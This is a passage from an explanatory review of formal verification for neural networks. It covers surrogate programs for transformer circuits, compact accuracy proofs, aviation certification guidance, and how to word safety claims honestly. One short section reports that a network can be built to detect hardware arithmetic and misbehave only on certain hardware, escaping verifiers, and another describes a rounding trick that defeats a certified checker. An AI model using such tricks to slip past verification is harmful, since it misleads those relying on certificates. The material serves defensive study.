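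That leaves 2²⁰ possible pairs (about a million), so running the original network on all of them would show directly whether it adds correctly. The proof is more useful to someone who intends to run the program. It was also unusually easy to extract programs from these networks, because MIPS had searched for the smallest network that could do each task.

### Circuits in a transformer

Modern language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's, and MLP layers, which are small ordinary neural networks, process each position separately. The model's final output is a score for every possible next token.

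A circuit is a chosen set of these components and the connections between them. To run a circuit by itself, researchers have to decide what to do with the rest of the model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) sets the contribution of every connection outside the circuit to zero, so the circuit becomes a smaller model with its own outputs.

Somani studied two simple tasks. In the first, the text opens a quotation with a single or double quotation mark, and the circuit has to score the matching closing mark higher than the other one. The second task is the same with square and curly brackets. Only the two candidate tokens are compared, so a circuit can pass even if it scores a third token higher than both.

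There are three ways to verify such a circuit:

- In direct verification, the verifier works with the circuit's own weights.
- With an external surrogate, a small network imitates the circuit, and the verifier compares a proposed program with that small network.
- With an installed program, the researcher replaces part of the model with a program and verifies the changed circuit.

Direct verification worked for a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, whose circuits had three and six connections and whose tasks each had only 128 possible inputs. Direct verification didn't work for a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads. An attention head computes its attention weights by multiplying pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, and a model of this size has too many of these products for a solver to handle.

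### Near-perfect circuits on fresh prompts

Before changing the larger model's attention heads, Somani looked for circuits that already did the two tasks. Each round used one set of prompts to find circuits and a fresh set to test them, so no circuit was tested on prompts that had influenced its selection. Somani then added the prompts from that round to those used in the next search.

| Prompts used in the search | Quote circuit on fresh prompts | Bracket circuit on fresh prompts |
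|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 of 256 | 247 of 256 |
| 512 | 256 of 256 | 255 of 256 |
| 768 | 511 of 512 | 512 of 512 |

The first bracket circuit was right on every prompt used to find it but wrong on nine new ones. The next circuit, found using twice as many prompts, was still wrong on one. The last made no mistakes, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 attention heads, so it hardly narrowed down where the behaviour comes from. Its perfect score is also not a proof, because by the 3/n rule the error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

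Both tasks require finding the opening mark and copying its type, so the difference in circuit size is weak evidence of how hard they are. The difference seems to depend on how this particular model happened to spread the work across its parts.

An earlier pilot had produced perfect scores on both tasks, but its 128 prompts turned out to be 16 prompts repeated eight times. Somani therefore did not use the pilot as evidence of how the circuits handle new prompts.

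### An explanation refuted by a solver

Somani tried the external surrogate on circuits from a different kind of transformer, which other researchers trained to use very few connections. For each circuit, a small ReLU network learned to reproduce its outputs, and a search produced a short program that matched all the available examples. A solver then searched a bounded domain for any input on which the program and the small network differed.

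The bracket program passed the solver's check, but the quote program did not, although both had matched 100% of their examples. The solver found a three-token input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, for which the quote program chose a double quotation mark while the small network and the circuit both chose a single one.

The program was supposed to describe what the circuit does, including its mistakes, and on this input it doesn't, even though its answer looks right for the task. The counterexample rules out only this program and others built from the same template, so a richer program might still describe the circuit correctly.

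### Installing a program in the model

Since the search had not found a small, exact circuit, Somani built one for the quotation task. The base model already differed from standard GPT-2 in ways that make verification easier. For example, Somani had removed its normalisation layers, which rescale values by an amount that depends on the input. Removing them raised the model's average prediction error only slightly, from 3.1969 to 3.2056.

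The quote circuit used two attention heads, 7.11 (layer 7, head 11) and 9.0 (layer 9, head 0). For each head, Somani searched for a short program that uses only the tokens and their positions to compute where the head attends. Learned weights still determined what the head copied from those positions. Somani accepted a program only if the circuit then gave the right answer on all 1,280 prompts from the last round of the search.

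The first attempts retrained the whole model to work with the programs. One retrained model got every answer right, but removing both programs changed none of its answers, so the programs weren't necessary.

Somani therefore removed heads 7.11 and 9.0 from the model as it was before the programs. It still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly (98.1%). The model already had a backup route for closing quotations, and retraining had only extended it to the remaining 24 prompts. When Somani removed the whole circuit, the model got 710 right, little better than guessing.

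The final version froze every weight outside the program heads and trained only the weights inside them. Removing the programs therefore leaves exactly what it left before training, so the training can't have created a new way around them. After training, the complete model and the circuit on its own both got all 1,280 prompts right.

A last search showed that the circuit didn't need head 9.0. The remaining circuit has three connections:

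token embeddings → first MLP layer → program head 7.11 → scores.

### What the proof covers

Somani proved four properties of this circuit on the 1,280 prompts:

- It chooses the correct closing mark every time.
- Changing the irrelevant content of a prompt to that of another prompt in the set doesn't change the choice.
- Every connection is necessary, because removing any one of them makes the circuit wrong on 640 prompts.
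- The choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's final internal state shifts by up to 0.01.

The checks took 67 seconds in total. They were quick because fixing the prompt also fixes which positions the program reads, and the rest of the circuit then reduces to exact arithmetic with fractions.

The last property is the only one that covers infinitely many cases. Each candidate's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final state. If every number can shift by up to ε, the lead of one candidate over the other can shrink by at most

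ε × (sum of the absolute differences between their weights).

For example, if the lead is 3 and the weight differences add up to 150, the choice is safe for any shift below 3/150 = 0.02. The smallest such limit on any of the 1,280 prompts was 0.0151. This shows robustness to changes inside the model, but not that the circuit would handle a reworded prompt.

Running the circuit on a list of 1,280 prompts would be enough to check the other properties, as Somani acknowledges for the comparison of answers. Running the complete model on every prompt also shows directly that it answers them all correctly.

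The proof covers the circuit's behaviour when the rest of the model is switched off. In the complete model, the backup route also operates, and it can handle all but 24 of the prompts without the program heads. Removing only the program heads would therefore leave the behaviour mostly intact.

Somani does not claim that the original attention heads follow the program, or that the unmodified model contains a three-connection circuit. Somani also makes no claim about prompts outside the 1,280, and reports a counterexample among those outside prompts. The paper does not claim to verify the whole language model, the scores of all other tokens, or the bracket task at this size.

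Inserting the programs modestly reduced the model's general language ability. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 24.7 to 25.6. Somani didn't test the modified model on a broad set of other tasks.

### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced far more of each model but proved nothing about the result. They gave a language model examples of an attention head's attention patterns and prompted it to write a Python program that reproduces them. Generating programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

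Each program's score was its overlap with the real head divided by their combined total. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on one word and 20% on another, and the program puts 100% on the first. The overlap is 0.8 and the combined total is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, so the score is 67%. With the best available program for each head, the average score was 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for Llama-3B, which has about three billion parameters.

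For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, a small Llama model, the best program was one written for a different head. Many heads therefore seem to follow a few common patterns, such as attending to the first token.

When Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the heads with programs, starting with the heads whose programs scored best, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average. With programs of the wrong type, replacing only 5% to 10% of the heads raised perplexity by more than 1,000%.

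But some of the replaced heads may have contributed little. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs. Replacing a head that the model can do without is a poor test of whether the program explains that head. In the other models, replacing heads with programs gave better perplexity than deleting them at every level tested.

These results are averages, so we can't infer much from them about any particular prompt. A program that scores 79% also differs from the head it approximates often enough that a proof about the program wouldn't carry over to the head.

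In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) convert a whole transformer, instead of single heads, into a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. They first rewrite the trained model as an equivalent program, then remove pieces and test whether the rest is enough to do the task. For small transformers that generalized to inputs longer than those in training, this often left a short, readable program. The rewriting is designed to preserve the model's behaviour, but the removal depends on tests, so the short program is less certain to match the model than the long one.

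### Proofs about the original transformer

An extracted explanation can also help prove something about the unmodified model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to find circuits with guarantees that hold over continuous ranges of inputs and of values for the parts outside the circuit. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start with an observation about where a transformer's attention goes on one input, then prove whether it holds for all small changes to that input.

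In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) aim for a guarantee about a model's accuracy over its whole domain. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

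They found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. With the numbers 10, 9, 8 and 7, the 10 receives about 71% of the attention. If the other three numbers are much smaller, the 10 receives nearly all of the attention.

To turn this explanation into a proof, they write a program that reads the model's weights and computes a lower bound on its accuracy. They prove that this bound holds whatever the weights are. A poor explanation can make the bound too low to be useful, but it can't make the bound false. This is the main difference from a proof about a surrogate, where an inaccurate surrogate can pass a check that the original network would fail.

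One method uses the fact that the model's attention takes weighted averages. To show that the model is right on 50, 12, 31, 7, it is enough to show that it is right on simpler lists such as 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7. These keep the largest and last numbers and contain at most three different numbers, so there are far fewer lists to check. A faster method also uses the explanation of the attention head. It groups all the numbers well below the largest, since the head gives them little weight, and assumes their effect is as harmful as possible.

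| Method | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder error limits | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method needs about four million times fewer calculations than running every input, and the saving grows with the length of the list. Each extra number multiplies the possible inputs by 64, while the work for the simpler lists grows only with the square of the list's length.

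The faster proofs are weaker because they assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Like a verifier that bounds two networks separately, they can fail to account for values that cancel out. The difference between the last two rows comes mainly from a trick for tracking such cancellations.

A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong, so it supports only a claim about average accuracy.

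### Extending compact proofs to other models

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. It uses its explanation of how a network works to build a surrogate, an idealised version of the network, and uses the real weights to bound the gap between the two on each input. The proof then counts the inputs where the correct answer's lead in the surrogate is too large for the gap to overturn, so the result applies to the original network. The proof ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate any explanation of how a model works, and here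 they distinguished a fuller explanation from two less complete ones.

The main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models is that errors build up. In the largest-number task, Gross and colleagues could closely approximate the product of several weight matrices with one simple pattern. When they approximated each matrix separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

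The other obstacle is that people had to write a new proof strategy for each kind of model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, which is a separate model trained to describe the activity in many layers of a network using one shared list of features. If ε is the error in the description of one layer, the error in the next is at most

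K·ε + the new error at that layer,

where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the layer can magnify a difference. As with Prabhakar's merged neurons, the total can therefore grow quickly with depth.

The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They obtained a meaningful guarantee for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. Part of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron at once. Penalising this during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of the activity at each neuron from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. This simplifies the calculation, but the remaining errors are too large for a useful proof about the whole model.

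## Writing and reviewing a safety claim that rests on a surrogate

Most readers of a safety claim see a single sentence, such as "our controller is formally verified", which can be true of the surrogate but false of the deployed network. Somani guards against this confusion by listing what the circuit proofs don't cover. A shorter statement is usually enough if it tells a reviewer which model the proof is about and how the proof relates to the deployed one.

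### A checklist for the claim

| The claim names | The reviewer asks |
|---|---|
| The model that will run | Is it the model in the proof, with the same weights and number format? |
| The domain | Which inputs can occur in use but lie outside it? |
| The property | Could a useless or dangerous model satisfy it? |
| The evidence linking surrogate to network | Does it hold for every input or only for a sample, and how did the team draw the sample? |
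| The environment model | What did the team simplify, and does the proof allow for the error? |

It's best to start by identifying which model will run. If it is the surrogate, the safety claim doesn't need a link to the original network, and the reviewer can move on to the domain.

If the deployed system runs the original network rather than the surrogate, the safety claim can be only as strong as the evidence linking the two. If the difference between their outputs is proven to be smaller than the margin by which the surrogate satisfies the property, the report can claim that "the network satisfies the property on every input in the domain". Agreement on all of 20,000 random samples supports only the claim that "with 95% confidence, the network violates the property on at most 0.015% of inputs drawn from the same distribution". Even the drone decision trees' 97.9% fidelity doesn't justify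 the first claim.

Verifying a property of single decisions doesn't require an environment model, but the writer should state in the claim that none was used. Otherwise people may read "never commands more than 2 m/s²" as "never crashes".

A reviewer should also ask how many surrogates the team extracted before one passed, and should redo the simplest calculations. Doing so would have caught the error that halved Xiang and Shao's bound on the gap.

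### Changes to the network after the proof

A link between a surrogate and a network applies to one set of weights. If the team retrains the network, the proof about the surrogate still holds, but the link applies only to the old weights, so the team has to measure or prove it again for the new ones.

If the team quantises the original network for deployment, the safety claim also needs a bound on the gap between the original and quantised networks. In the earlier acceleration example, the surrogate had a margin of 0.4 m/s² and the gap bound was 0.3. If the team proves that the quantised network stays within 0.05 of the original, the total gap is at most 0.35 and the property still holds. If the second bound were 0.15, the total bound would be 0.45, which exceeds the margin, so the proof would no longer cover the network in the car.

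The claim should therefore identify the exact weights file, for example by a checksum.

### What aviation guidance requires

Aircraft manufacturers face a similar problem when they convert a trained model to run on flight hardware. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses it in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). In the paper's objectives, the "inference model" is the version that runs on the target hardware.

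| Objective | What the company seeking approval should do |
|---|---|
| LM-06 | Document any optimisation after training that may affect behaviour, such as pruning or quantisation, and assess its impact |
| IMP-01 | Set requirements for the implementation, including tolerances for comparing the two models' outputs |
| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion and optimisation, and validate its impact on behaviour and performance |
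| IMP-06 | Verify that no transformation has adversely altered the model's defined properties |
| IMP-07 | Assess how differences between the training platform and the one used to verify the inference model could affect it |
| IMP-08 | Evaluate the inference model on the test data |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | Verify the inference model's stability, and its robustness in adverse conditions |
| IMP-11 | Verify the inference model against its requirements once it is part of the larger system |

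IMP-06 is the closest to the surrogate problem, because the company has evidence about one model and runs another. EASA wants the company to list the properties that should carry over to the model it runs, and expects that showing they do will take specific methods such as formal verification. The tolerance in IMP-01 is a requirement the company sets, not a proved gap bound.

IMP-07 doesn't apply if the company verifies all the model's properties on the inference model itself, on the target platform.

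These objectives are awkward to apply to distillation because a distilled tree keeps none of the network's weights. If the tree will run in flight, the cautious reading is that it is a newly trained model and needs full verification as one. If the tree is only used as evidence about the network, the company still has to meet the objectives for the network.

EASA calls formal methods promising for checking robustness, but says they currently seem limited to local evaluations, which cover small regions of inputs. It studied these methods with the aerospace supplier Collins Aerospace in *IPC Project ForMuLA*. In slides on the project, Collins Aerospace (2023) describes using them to check the stability, robustness and monotonicity (the output moves in only one direction as a given input rises) of a model that estimates a component's remaining useful life. The two organizations also proposed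 using formal methods to meet several of EASA's certification objectives.

This guidance is still changing. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March and EASA hasn't yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the specifications to individual areas of aviation.

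The industry standard, which the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing together as ED-324 and ARP6983, is also unfinished. According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), the standard's main aim for implementation is "semantics preservation", meaning that the model on the final hardware must behave like the trained one. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) explains that, under the draft process, engineers write a description of the trained model, implement that description, and then verify that the result replicates the trained model.

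The draft first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in use. It also excludes the two most critical of aviation's five assurance levels. It defers reinforcement learning to a second issue, so most of the network policies that researchers distil would be out of scope. It's unclear whether a decision tree trained on such a policy's labelled decisions would qualify.

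An early ballot on ED-324 drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but that month's annual report from EUROCAE (2026) still lists it as under development.

### Rounding errors that break a proof

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Parallel hardware can change the order of additions from one run to the next, so the same network may give slightly different outputs on the same input.

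The implementation gap is the difference between the network in the proof and the network on the hardware. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that an attacker can exploit this gap by building a network that detects the order or precision of the arithmetic and misbehaves only on certain hardware. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

Rounding can also break a proof about an honestly trained network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained two image classifiers and searched for failures as follows:

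1. Take an image that the verifier has proved robust, and change its brightness until the verifier can only just prove it.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted variation of that image that comes closest to changing the answer.
3. Change the pixels of that variation by tiny random amounts, around 0.0000002 on a scale from 0 to 1, until the running network gives a different answer.

They tried this on 64 images with five standard ways of running the networks. In 82 of the 320 cases, the network's answer changed within a region that the verifier had reported as safe.

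One of the five used the Winograd algorithm, which speeds up image networks by doing fewer multiplications. It accounted for 32 of the 82 failures. EASA lists this algorithm among the optimisations a company may make during implementation, provided the company confirms that behaviour stays within the tolerances. A test on ordinary images would probably miss these failures, because they occur only where the verifier's proof barely succeeds.

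Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a more cautious checker. Its developers had formally verified it, and it does its own calculations in exact fractions. It certifies an image if, for every competing class,

lead > L·r,

where the lead is the chosen class's score minus the competitor's, L limits how quickly the lead can change, and r is the largest permitted change to the image. L is usually an overestimate, so the extra caution might have absorbed the rounding errors.

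Murray found counterexamples for all three networks tested, but only at values of r between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The search found none at the values people use, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits. For ordinary networks like these, rounding seems to be a minor risk.

Murray then altered the digit network by adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, so adding a million to a signal of 0.03 and then subtracting it can erase the signal.

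The change reduced the network's accuracy on test images from 98.40% to 98.33%. The checker certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. After a similar change to a network for small colour photographs, 7.9% of the certified images had counterexamples.

Murray's remedy is to require, in essence,

lead > L·r + D,

where D is a proved limit on how much rounding can change the comparison anywhere within distance r of the image. This is the transfer rule again. The network in exact arithmetic acts as a surrogate for the one on the hardware, and D is the gap bound. The new checker rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. It certified somewhat fewer images overall, with a noticeable loss only for the colour photographs.

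Murray also notes that a proof assistant checked the theory, but the program that certifies the images is a separate Python implementation that nobody has verified.

How much rounding matters depends on the surrogate. A tree that compares one stored measurement at a time with a stored threshold does no rounding, so a proof about it carries over to the hardware almost unchanged. Oblique trees and small networks compute weighted sums, which involves rounding, so they need an allowance like D. Agreement measured on samples already includes the effect of rounding if the team runs the network on the hardware and software it will use in deployment.

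Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. A model file may not fully identify an implementation. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the common exchange format ONNX leaves out details that a verifier needs, so some researchers verify the network's program code instead. A claim should name the number format, software library and hardware as well as the weights.

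### A car with a learned model for a camera

A surrogate can also replace part of the environment. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies a simulated car that must stop before reaching an obstacle. One network uses a camera image to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and another controls how hard the car brakes.

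No formula describes everything a camera might see, so the researchers replaced the camera with a learned model that generates an image from the car's distance and speed and a few adjustable inputs. In their version, the adjustable inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting. A verifier can then bound all the images the model could generate and follow their effects through both networks.

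They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

| Camera model | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, greyscale images | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Their model, colour images | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The abstract accurately describes the greyscale result as resolving "the entire state space". A hurried reader could take this to mean that the car is always safe, but more than a third of the cells contain a failure.

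The complete result also relies on the less realistic camera model. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, its images scored 0.449 against frames from the simulator, while the colour model's images scored 0.823.

Akinwande and colleagues are careful to say that their guarantees hold for the system with the learned camera model, and that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". They add that they trained and tested the model only on simulated images, and that the colour result uses a different distance-estimating network from the original benchmark.

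A failure found this way is also provisional until somebody reproduces it with the real camera. More realistic models would make both kinds of result more informative. But a real camera has no exact mathematical description, so measurements will have to link the models to it.

### Rewriting an overstated claim

Suppose a company publishes this claim:

> Formal verification proves that our neural network always brakes in time.

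Its engineers had distilled the network into a decision tree and proved a property of the tree. They then compared the two models on a new sample, and the network runs in the car. An accurate version would be:

> Braking network 4.2 controls the car and runs in 16-bit arithmetic. We distilled it into a decision tree and proved that the tree commands full braking whenever the gap to the obstacle is under 30 metres and the speed is between 10 and 30 metres per second. On the car's own computer, we ran both models on 20,000 new, independent states within those ranges, drawn from motorway recordings, and their commands always matched. With 95% confidence, the network fails to command full braking in at most 0.015% of states drawn this way. We have not proved that the network commands full braking in every state within those ranges. We did not model the car's motion, so this result does not show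 that the car stops in time.

The last sentence matters as much as the one about the network. At 30 metres per second, a car that slows by 8 m/s² needs about 56 metres to stop. The network could therefore command full braking in every state the property covers, and the car could still hit a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead.

If the company ran the tree in the car, it could leave out the sample and claim that the controller commands full braking in every state in the domain. To claim that the car stops in time, the company would still need a proof about complete runs that includes a model of the brakes, tyres and road.
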